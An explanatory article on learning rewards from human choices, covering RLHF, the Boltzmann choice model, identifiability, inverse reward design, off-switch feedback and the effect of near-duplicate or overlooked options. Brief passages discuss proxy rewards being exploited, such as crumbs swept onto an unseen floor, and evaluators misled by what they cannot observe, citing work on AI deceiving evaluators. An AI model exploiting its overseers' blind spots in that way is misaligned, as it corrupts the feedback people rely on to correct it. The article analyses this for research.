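# Learning rewards from human choices when people cannot evaluate the reward directly

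## How a choice can reveal a reward that nobody can calculate

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from how they act, instead of from a written specification. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program fits a numerical measure of quality to their choices, and further training steers the system towards behaviour that scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude were all trained with some version of RLHF. The people making the comparisons usually could not calculate the measure themselves, and sometimes they cannot see or understand all of the behaviour. How much their choices still reveal depends on what one assumes about how people choose, which psychologists, statisticians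 and economists studied long before computer scientists did.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to clean a table, one of the examples that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses to argue for learning from comparisons. A *trajectory* is a full record of one attempt, including every movement of the robot and everything that happened as a result. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, such as a positive number for wiping up a spill or a negative one for breaking a glass. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over the whole attempt. (Many formulas also discount later steps, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.) The robot chooses its movements by a rule called its *policy*, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

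Writing the reward function is hard because it has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how to express "a clean table" in those terms. Simple substitutes tend to go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for every crumb that leaves the tabletop may sweep the crumbs onto the floor. Christiano and colleagues therefore inferred the reward function from the choices of an *evaluator*, a person who watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one.

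### Why the evaluator cannot just give a score

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives three reasons why the simpler method, showing the evaluator each trajectory and asking for its return, fails.

The evaluator may not see the whole trajectory. A camera above the table does not show the crumbs on the floor, and a person who asks a software assistant for help does not usually watch the commands it runs in the background. Christiano and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. The standard reward functions for their simulated robots penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because torques are not visible in a video.

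An evaluator who can see everything may still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where the evaluator can read every line but lacks the competence to tell whether the proof is correct. Christiano and colleagues may have met a milder version of this problem with the Atari game Q*bert. Their system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

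Even an evaluator who sees and understands everything may be unable to put a number on the reward. If one attempt leaves streaks on the table and another leaves it spotless but chips a cup, most people could not say how many streaks a chip is worth, though many would know which attempt they preferred.

Choosing gets round this last difficulty. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also had a technical advantage on the simulated robots: they worked much better as training data even than exact scores supplied by a program, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. (On Atari games neither kind of data was consistently better.)

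But asking for a choice does not help when the evaluator cannot see the floor or follow the proof. They will pick whichever option seems better given what they think happened, so inferring the true return from their choice requires further assumptions about what they believe and the mistakes they make. The basic theory avoids this problem by assuming an evaluator who sees both trajectories in full and understands them.

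### From percentages to returns

A single choice of A over B shows little more than that A's return is probably higher. Most of the information about how much higher comes from inconsistency in people's choices. People waver between two attempts of nearly equal quality but rarely when one is far better, so the percentage of times they pick A is a clue to the size of the gap.

The *Boltzmann choice model* makes the clue exact. Under this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its return times a constant. For two options this works out as

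P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where G(A) and G(B) are the two returns and β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the evaluator is flipping a coin. The larger β is, the more reliably they pick the better option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the same rule for any number of options, including words or the press of an off switch, once a "grounding function" has translated these into robot behaviour.

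The formula can also be used to calculate the gap in return from people's choices. The percentage choosing A divided by the percentage choosing B gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap. In an example with β = 1, attempt A leaves the table clean, B leaves streaks and C breaks a glass. Evaluators pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time.

| Pair | Share choosing the first | Odds | Gap in return |
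|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% (observed) | 2.7 | about 1 |
| B and C | 88% (observed) | 7.3 | about 2 |
| A and C | 95% (predicted) | about 20 | about 3 |

The evaluators calculated nothing, but their choices place the three attempts on a scale. If C has a return of 0, then B has 2 and A has 3. The last row is a test of the model because it wasn't used to calculate the first two gaps. If evaluators picked A over C only 80% of the time, no set of three returns could fit all the percentages with a single β, so the model would be wrong about the evaluators. That could happen if they pay attention to streaks when comparing A with B but forget about them once there is broken glass, or if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

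Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the rule behind this test to a 1955 paper by Good. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. An equivalent check is whether the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A occurs exactly as often as the reverse cycle. In this example, each should occur about 3% of the time.

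Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers trained a neural network to assign a number to each step in a clip so that the totals predicted the choices as well as possible. Because one network scores every clip, many single judgments of similar clips can replace hundreds of repeated judgments of one pair, which nobody collects in practice. On standard simulated robot tasks with a true reward function for comparison, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a reward function for them.

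"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adjusts the formula because it predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in return is large enough, whereas real people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. The paper assumes a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which limits the predicted probability of choosing the better option to 95%.

### Where the model came from

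The idea of building a scale from inconsistent judgments goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who applied it to things such as handwriting specimens and children's drawings in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, from the same year, he noted that the method needs no objective standard of a correct answer, only the proportions in which people judge alike. Thurstone assumed that fluctuations in judgment follow a bell curve. This gives a slightly different formula from the one now in use, though Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit data about equally well. Zermelo published the current formula in 1928, for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is usually named after them. In a later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley lists food technology, marketing research and sport among its main uses. Luce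 extended the rule from pairs to larger sets of options in 1959, and Daniel McFadden brought it into economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips of behaviour in 2017 and compared their rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts who will win. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) still uses the same formula to describe preference-based learning.

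McFadden also tested this kind of model with a forecast. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco, his team surveyed commuters and used their existing travel choices to predict how many would ride it. The official forecast was about 15% of work trips. McFadden's was 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He later admitted in Access Magazine that his team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. This is a concern for learning values from choices, because a model can predict the total almost perfectly while misjudging what the choosers care about. A system trained on the inferred values would then learn the same errors.

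### Noise as the unit of measurement

Setting β = 1 in the table-cleaning example is closer to choosing a unit than to assuming how careful the evaluators are. The formula uses only the product of β and the gap in return, so a 73% preference fits β = 1 with a gap of 1, β = 2 with a gap of 0.5, and β = 0.1 with a gap of 10 equally well. A careless evaluator with strong preferences can therefore produce the same choice data as a careful one with weak preferences, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Thurstone said openly that his scale had an arbitrary zero point and that its unit was the spread of the judge's own fluctuations.

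As long as a single β holds for every pair, this does not harm training, because multiplying all returns by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. But if the noise differs from one option to the next, the inferred rewards can be wrong. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example with three specimens whose perceived quality fluctuates by different amounts. B's fluctuations are 1.5 times as large as A's, and C's are 1.5 times as large as B's. He spaced the specimens so that judges should prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the second gap in quality is 1.5 times the first. An analyst who assumed equal noise would wrongly infer that the two gaps were equal. The same mistake could occur in RLHF, since some pairs of answers are much harder to compare than others.

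A perfectly consistent evaluator reveals less about the reward than one whose choices are somewhat noisy. Jeon and colleagues note that as β grows without limit, each choice shows only that the chosen option has a return at least as high as the others. Someone who always picks A over B and B over C could have returns of 3, 2 and 0 in mind, or 100, 2 and 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking alone can't settle which policy to train. Suppose one policy always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C the other half. The policy that always produces B has the higher expected return under the first set of returns (2 against 1.5), but the lower one under the second (2 against 50).

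Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that, in general, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. They also warned that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the gaps in this way. The scale of 3, 2 and 0 therefore depends a good deal on the assumed formula as well as on the evaluators.

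### What unlimited choices would settle

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. Reward learning can use a looser standard, because it doesn't need to resolve differences that never change the best policy. In the basic case, evaluators see full trajectories and follow the Boltzmann model with a known β. Skalse and colleagues proved, and Lang and colleagues restate, that the evaluators' choice probabilities then determine the return of every trajectory up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best policy.

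Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so one can set the return of any trajectory to zero and infer every other return from its comparison with that trajectory. This recovers the returns up to an unknown constant, because adding 50 to every return does not change the differences between them, and so does not change the choices. The ranking of policies also stays the same, so the comparisons determine the best policy.

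Comparisons of whole attempts do not determine the reward of each step. Suppose the robot gets an extra point whenever it lifts a cup and loses a point whenever it sets one down. If it always starts and finishes with an empty gripper, and later steps count as much as earlier ones, every attempt has the same return as before, so comparing whole attempts cannot reveal the change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change *potential shaping*, and it does not affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues show that if evaluators compare fragments of every length, including a single step against nothing, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur.

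All of this assumes that every pair is compared so often that its percentage is known exactly, which no real project achieves. It also assumes that the choice model is correct. Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for real people. Lang and colleagues say the Boltzmann assumption is false in practice, but they consider it optimistic and expect the problems with real evaluators to be at least as bad as those they derive from it.

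## The view that feedback is a noisy choice of the better behaviour

The Boltzmann model may be false in detail, but researchers can apply it to much more than pairs of video clips. Someone who grabs a robot's arm, tells the robot to keep off the rug or switches it off is also making a choice, even though nobody has listed the options. Jeon and colleagues argue that a learning system can treat many such actions as *reward-rational choice*. The person picks from an often unstated set of options, and is more likely to pick an option if the behaviour it stands for has a higher return.

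This view is attractive largely because it requires little of people, who don't even have to intend to give feedback. It also lets a system learn more from each action than it would by taking the action literally. For example, a robot that responds to a push only by moving aside will take the same path next time. If it treats the push as a choice, it can infer what was wrong with the path and plan other paths differently.

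### Options and what they stand for

Applying the idea to a new kind of feedback takes two ingredients. One is the *choice set*, meaning all the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. The other is the *grounding function*, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a sentence or a button press has no return of its own. The probability that the person picks option c is then

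P(c) = exp(β·G(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·G(ψ(c′)))

where ψ is the grounding function, G is the return, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could stand for several trajectories, G(ψ(c)) is their average return. For two trajectories that stand for themselves, this is the formula for comparisons again.

The system learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the person's choice under that function, and rescales the products to add up to one. The formula's sum over the available options matters because what a choice reveals about the reward depends on which options the person passed over.

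| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |
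| Praise or punishment | Praise; punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state in which people could have left it | The past human behaviour that would have led to that state |
| Off switch | Press; do nothing | Press: the robot stays where it is. Do nothing: it carries on with its plan |

A demonstration usually gives more information than a comparison because the person chooses it over many alternatives at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If both paths in a comparison reach the goal, the person's answer can show that the rug is bad but reveals nothing about the goal. A person giving a demonstration also rejects all the paths that never reach the goal, which shows that the goal matters. But nobody observes the choice set of a demonstration, and a wrong guess about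 it can distort the inference.

The main difficulty with a correction is the grounding, because the person moves the arm at a single moment and the system has to infer what that implies for the rest of the movement. It keeps the start and end of the path fixed, bends everything in between, and compares the result with the paths that other pushes would have produced.

Instructions show most clearly how the options a person didn't choose affect what a system can infer from their choice. A robot told to avoid the water could obey by never moving, but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. Suppose the robot can either walk to the goal without getting wet or stand still, and the person can say only "avoid the water", which fits both behaviours, or "stand still", which fits one. If the person values reaching the goal at 4 and standing still at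 0, the behaviours that fit "avoid the water" are worth 2 on average and the one that fits "stand still" is worth 0, so with β = 1 the person says "avoid the water" 88% of the time. If the two values are swapped, the instructions are worth 2 and 4, and the person says "avoid the water" only 12% of the time. With equal prior odds, a system that hears "avoid the water" should therefore infer an 88% chance that the person wants the robot to reach the goal. A system that ignored the option of saying "stand still" would stay at 50%.

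Studies of human trainers found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so their praise and punishment are not simply rewards of +1 and −1. Someone who expected the robot to fail badly may praise a mediocre attempt. In the table, praise therefore means only that the attempt was better than expected.

A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, even if it never saw anyone in it. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and is still pristine, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. Jeon and colleagues had to modify the original learning methods slightly to fit the room, the off switch and praise into their scheme, so the scheme's unity is partly a result of those changes.

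### Pressing the off switch

Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to have a return of +5 or −5, and stopping has a return of 0. The person presses "off". With β = 1, the formula gives a 99.3% chance of a press if the plan is worth −5 and a 0.7% chance if it is worth +5. The probability that the plan was bad is therefore 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.007), or 99.3%. With β = 0.2, the chances of a press are 73% and 27%, so the probability that the plan was bad is 73%. How strongly a press suggests a bad plan therefore depends on how reliable the robot's designers assume the person to be.

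The person only had to see that stopping looked better; they didn't need to know that the plan was worth −5. The robot can then lower its estimate of the plan's value and avoid similar plans in future.

Doing nothing is an option in the choice set, so it also counts as evidence. If the person leaves the switch alone, the same calculation with β = 1 gives a 99.3% probability that the plan is worth +5. That conclusion is reasonable if they are standing next to the robot and watching it, but absurd if they have left the room.

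### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a written reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She forgets about lava, and when the robot later encounters some, nothing in her reward function reliably discourages it from driving through.

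Alice could not have calculated the true return in every situation the robot might meet, because she had not thought of them all, but she could tell whether it behaved well on the maps she had in mind. The central assumption of inverse reward design is that a designer is more likely to choose a stand-in reward function if it produces behaviour with a higher *true* return in the *training* environment. In reward-rational choice, the options are all the stand-in functions Alice might have written, and each corresponds to how a robot optimising it would behave on her training maps. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible stand-ins can differ from the set of possible true reward functions, so the method can work even if the designer cannot write down what she wants.

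This leaves the robot rightly uncertain about lava. On a map without lava, reward functions that punish, ignore or reward lava all lead to the same behaviour. They therefore give Alice's choice the same probability, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. The robot does learn that she prefers dirt to grass, because that preference affected its route.

Calculating the probability that Alice would choose one stand-in takes a lot of computation, because the system has to know how well every alternative would have done, and each alternative is a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to sample a limited number of alternatives. The other was to work out how the robot would behave on the training map under Alice's function, and then treat that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. This second shortcut uses her numbers only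 to determine which behaviour is good on that map.

The robot may still drive into lava even if it is uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose crossing a lava cell has a reward of −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and driving around it has a reward of −3. The average reward for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected return drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. The worst case for crossing is −10, so the robot goes around.

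They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test maps was lava. The measure was how often the robot entered a lava cell, compared with a robot that took the stand-in literally. There were four versions of the task:

- The robot had a sensor signal for lava, but the designer had never had a reason to give it a sensible weight.
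- Two sets of sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava signal, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The researchers fitted the stand-in to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the stand-in scored the label.

Inverse reward design reduced lava entries in the first two versions and did about as well with the raw measurements. The fourth version was much harder for every method because the classifier had to label lava as something familiar. There is a fair chance that such a classifier labels at least one lava cell as the target, and the label doesn't show that the cell was unusual.

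The experiment supports the reasoning more than the assumption about people, since no human designers took part. The researchers chose the stand-in rewards themselves, and did so at random in the first two versions. Their model of the designer also allows for random errors but not systematic ones. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

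A related proposal, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate stand-in reward function for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The system treats these functions as independent pieces of evidence about a single true reward.

### Several kinds of feedback at once

The same principle lets a system combine any feedback that has a choice set and a grounding function. If the choices are independent once the true reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply. For the robot whose plan is worth +5 or −5, a hurried press of the off switch with β = 0.2 makes the plan 2.7 times as likely to be bad as good. If the person later compares the plan with standing still, carefully enough for β = 1, and prefers standing still, that multiplies the odds by 148, to about 400 to 1. The press and the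 comparison don't need separate weights because β already determines how much each counts, though the weighting will be wrong if β is wrong.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 ways of weighting the three. A stand-in reward function that worked in two training environments ruled out many of these, but the rest still led to different behaviour in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining weightings led to equivalent behaviour in all four environments. The feedback was generated from a known set of true weights, so the example shows how the calculation works more than it tests the method with users.

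The system can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative about the reward. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first, when the system had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments.

When people can choose between several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also informative. Milli (2022) explains in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that someone may immediately turn off a robot that is about to do something disastrous, but may correct one that is merely doing something wrong. Jeon and colleagues model this as two successive choices, first of the kind of feedback and then of the specific action, such as how to push the robot or when to press the off switch. Each choice has its own rationality coefficient.

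In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a map with lava while a simulated person could correct it or switch it off. On one map every possible correction led through the lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that took account of the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad. On another map the person corrected the robot when they could have stopped it, which showed that reaching the goal was important. But when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative drew badly wrong conclusions. Real users may well press "off" because it is the only button they can find, so before relying on this inference, a designer would want some evidence that users weigh up the alternatives.

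### What recent experiments found

RLHF relies mainly on comparisons, and the framework lets researchers test whether other kinds of feedback would work better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly moving robots and driving tasks. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions, in which the simulated person scores or compares groups of similar situations, generally gave the best results, but they would be hard to collect from real people.

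Combining all six kinds of feedback worked less reliably. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' predictions. In one simulated running task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical single kind. This is a weak test of Jeon and colleagues' rule for combining feedback, which multiplies the probabilities of the choices under one shared reward function instead of averaging separate estimates.

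In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) came much closer to that rule by training one reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate probability formula for each. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, the combination scored between 93.5 and 100 in all six environments. Single kinds of feedback scored between 41 and 116, and demonstrations alone beat the policy trained on the true reward in a spacecraft landing task. Averaging separate models, which the researchers tried in four of the environments, scored between 47 and 94.

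Combining kinds of feedback helped partly because it provided more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous control tasks, but in the small grid worlds one informative kind often did better than a combination.

They also tested what happens when the model is wrong about the evaluator, for example by assuming that comparisons are less noisy than they are. In two grid worlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the error affected only comparisons, ratings or stops. Systems that used only the affected kind of feedback kept between 22% and 79%. Errors about demonstrations cut the combined system's performance to between 38% and 50%. Combining several kinds of feedback therefore gives some protection against a wrong model of the evaluator, but not when the error affects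 the most influential kind.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how far each kind of feedback from a perfect teacher can narrow down the reward. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it most and emergency stops least. With unlimited feedback, comparisons provably leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stops, because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, whereas a stop only compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself.

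Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that only a different environment would resolve. Alice's problem with the lava is an example, since more feedback on the same map would not help her. They therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks informative environments and then picks feedback within them. In simulated grid worlds, it reduced the loss on unseen maps to zero or nearly zero, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments did not. However, their teacher knows the true reward function, so the result shows the most that feedback could convey, not what a person unsure of the reward would convey.

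All three projects used simulated feedback, which follows the researchers' rules for what each signal means. *QuickLAP* (2025), which learns from physical corrections and spoken language together, shows how much easier this makes the task. In simulation, language alone did nearly as well as the full system, because each remark corresponded to one feature of the reward, such as avoiding an obstacle. When real people used the system, their remarks were often vague and sometimes contradicted their physical corrections.

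### Two translations of the same choice

The framework can still work when some of its assumptions about the chooser are wrong. A person who is trying to teach may pick the most instructive demonstration, even if another would have a higher return. Milli proved that assuming people simply choose good behaviour is still more robust than assuming they are teaching, and experiments with human data supported this. Temptation is a more serious problem. If people sometimes choose what they would reject on reflection, a system that ignores this cannot recover their considered preferences from what they consume. Milli's solution still treats people as choosing rationally, but between whole menus of options, which they compare before temptation sets in.

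All of this assumes that the person and the system translate the options in the same way. Even researchers differ on what pressing the off switch means. Larian and colleagues follow Jeon and colleagues in treating it as a preference for standing still over the rest of the plan. Baur and colleagues treat a stop as more likely the further the robot's actions fall short of the best available ones. An impatient supervisor might well stop a robot whose plan is worth +5 if another plan would have been worth +20. A robot using the first translation with β = 1, and considering only +5 and −5 as possible values for its plan, would conclude with 99.3% confidence that the plan was worse than doing nothing. The second translation would lead it to look for a better plan.

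A press is even more misleading if the person is mistaken about what the robot is doing. Suppose someone sees a robot arm swing towards a vase and hits the switch, although the arm was going to stop short and pick up a cloth. The person took "do nothing" to mean a broken vase, but the robot takes it to mean the plan it was following, which was worth +5. The same problem can occur with comparisons, even though their grounding function looks too trivial to go wrong. An evaluator who sees a clean tabletop but not the crumbs on the floor thinks they are choosing a clean room, while the system treats the choice as a preference for a trajectory that includes the crumbs. The grounding function could include the person's beliefs, but that requires knowing what they believe. Without that knowledge, a larger β makes the robot more confident in its mistake, and so does every further press made for the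 same reason.

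## Where the choice formula comes from and when it misleads

A smaller β would at least make the robot less sure of its mistake. One could therefore use β as a general allowance for human error by measuring how often people choose badly and setting β to match. How well that works depends on what kind of error the formula describes, and researchers have derived the formula from three quite different accounts of how people choose.

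### Settling, wavering and saving effort

Jeon and colleagues start with a person who settles for something good enough, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. The modeller knows only how far this person's choices fall short, on average, of the best available return. In the table-cleaning example, attempts A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the person chooses among all three and gets 2.64 on average, a shortfall of 0.36. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. The person might pick A 64% of the time and B the rest, or A 88% of the time and C the rest.

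To avoid guessing between such habits, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probabilities that fit what the modeller knows. This gives the Boltzmann formula, in which the logarithm of each option's probability rises linearly with its return, with slope β. Here β is about 1, and the person picks A 70.5% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%.

Every average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. A shortfall of zero means an infinite β, a shortfall of 1.33 (the average from picking at random in this example) means β = 0, and a larger shortfall means a negative β. The formula is a rule for guessing choice probabilities when only the average shortfall is known, not a description of how the person thinks. A modeller who also knows that people tend to overlook broken glass should therefore use different probabilities.

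Economists derive the formula from a claim about how people choose. In the version that McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces back to Thurstone, people always pick the option that looks best to them at that moment, but they see each option's value plus a random error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces the model similarly. If the errors are independent and all follow a particular lopsided bell curve, now usually called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between any two errors follows an S-shaped curve, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. The same errors give the formula for larger choice sets, and McFadden reports that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors does. The wider the errors spread, the smaller β is.

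McFadden also points out that the choices of one person who wavers are mathematically equivalent to those of a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes. If evaluators pick A over B 73% of the time, everyone may be slightly unsure, or 73% of them may firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. In the second case, nobody has made an error, and β measures disagreement between evaluators.

This matters because RLHF usually pools the choices of many people. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that with just two evaluators and two answers, no method can always recover the average of their rewards, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, two evaluators who each value A at 1.1 more than B will pick A 75% of the time. A pair in which one is indifferent and the other values A at 10 more will also pick A 75% of the time, although their average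 gap is 5 instead of 1.1.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the cost of thinking. An antelope that worked out every escape route before running would probably be eaten first. Their decision-maker has a default probability of choosing each option, p₀, and pays for moving away from it. They choose new probabilities p to maximise

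expected return − (1/β) × Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

where the sum measures the distance from the default and 1/β is its price. The solution is

p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × exp(β·G(x))

Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, β is 1, and the person picks each half the time by default. Always picking A would raise the average return by 0.5, but the penalty for deliberation would be 0.69. Picking A 73% of the time raises the average return by 0.23 with a penalty of 0.11. This is the best percentage, and it is again the one the Boltzmann formula gives.

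But the default may be uneven. If habit alone would lead the same person to choose B 80% of the time, they will pick A only 40% of the time, even though they value A more. A system that assumed an even default would estimate that B was better by about 0.4.

Reward learning normally assumes an even default. With that assumption and a positive β, all three derivations make the option with the highest true return the most likely choice. Errors are rarer when they lose more return, but otherwise have no consistent direction. An evaluator who cannot see the crumbs on the floor, however, will prefer the same bad attempt every time. Choosing a different positive β changes how often the formula predicts errors, but does not give them a consistent direction.

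### Two buses and a car

The formula can fail even when people know exactly what they are choosing. Suppose commuters value a car and a bus equally, so half of them take each. The bus company then adds a second, identical bus. The formula assigns a third of the commuters to each option, so it predicts that two-thirds will go by bus. But nobody who preferred the car has any reason to switch. McFadden credits this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim.

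The formula fails here because it assumes independent errors. Someone who is in the mood for a bus today will like both buses, but the formula gives the second bus its own random error, and so an extra chance of looking best. Fitting β does not help, because all three options have the same value and the formula predicts a third for each whatever β is. McFadden's preferred solution was to let people's tastes for features vary, so that someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle also prefers it to the other, but in 1976 the calculations were impractical for more than four options.

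Near-duplicates are unavoidable when people demonstrate movements, because any path has endless slight variations. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing each option's weight in the formula by a measure of how many similar options there are. Each of the two buses then gets half its original weight, and the probability of choosing the car returns to 50%.

They tested this online with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. One group chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the adjusted formula predicted no change. The actual figure was 41%, which is clearly closer to the adjusted formula's prediction. But with only 37 people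 in this group, a real drop of several points is quite possible.

Duplicates also distort what a robot learns from a demonstration. If many other paths are similar to the demonstrated one, the formula's sum includes many other good options, so the demonstration looks like a fairly unlikely choice even under the correct reward. The robot then learns too little from that demonstration, and it learns too much from one with few similar paths. In simulations, each formula recovered the reward better when the simulated people followed that formula, so the advantage of the adjusted version depends on whether real people choose the way it assumes.

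Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance keeping it away from a laptop. The arm could take too many paths to consider them all, so the researchers calculated the formula's sum from random samples of paths and checked whether different samples led to the same conclusions. In the laptop task, the adjusted formula was more consistent when the samples contained 10 to 100 paths, and the two formulas were equally consistent with 300 or more. But when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the adjusted formula was less consistent. Nobody knew the true rewards, so it is unclear which formula was more accurate. The adjustment also requires someone to decide which features make two paths similar.

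Procaccia and colleagues showed that duplicates still do harm when evaluators see only two options at a time, if the evaluators disagree. If the data cover every pair of answers equally, the standard way of fitting a single reward function ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. In an example with three answers, evaluators prefer X to Y 60% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and X to Z 45% of the time.

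| Answer | Average win rate | After adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 52.5% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 53.3% |
| Z | 47.5% | 48.3% |

Adding the copy puts Y ahead of X, although nobody's preferences have changed. This could easily happen in practice, since language models write many of the answers that evaluators compare, and some of those answers are nearly the same. Procaccia and colleagues propose a solution similar to the one for robot paths. They give less weight to answers that resemble others in the data, and they proved that adding a near-duplicate then changes the fitted rewards only slightly. In a small test with answers to one prompt and language models as the evaluators, duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

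*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats resistance to near-duplicates as a natural first benchmark for reward learning, and restates the problem and the solution. It also notes that many prominent projects reduce evaluators' split votes to a majority label and discard the percentages as noise, which makes a 55% preference indistinguishable from a 95% preference.

### Options the person never had

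The choice set may also contain options that the person never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

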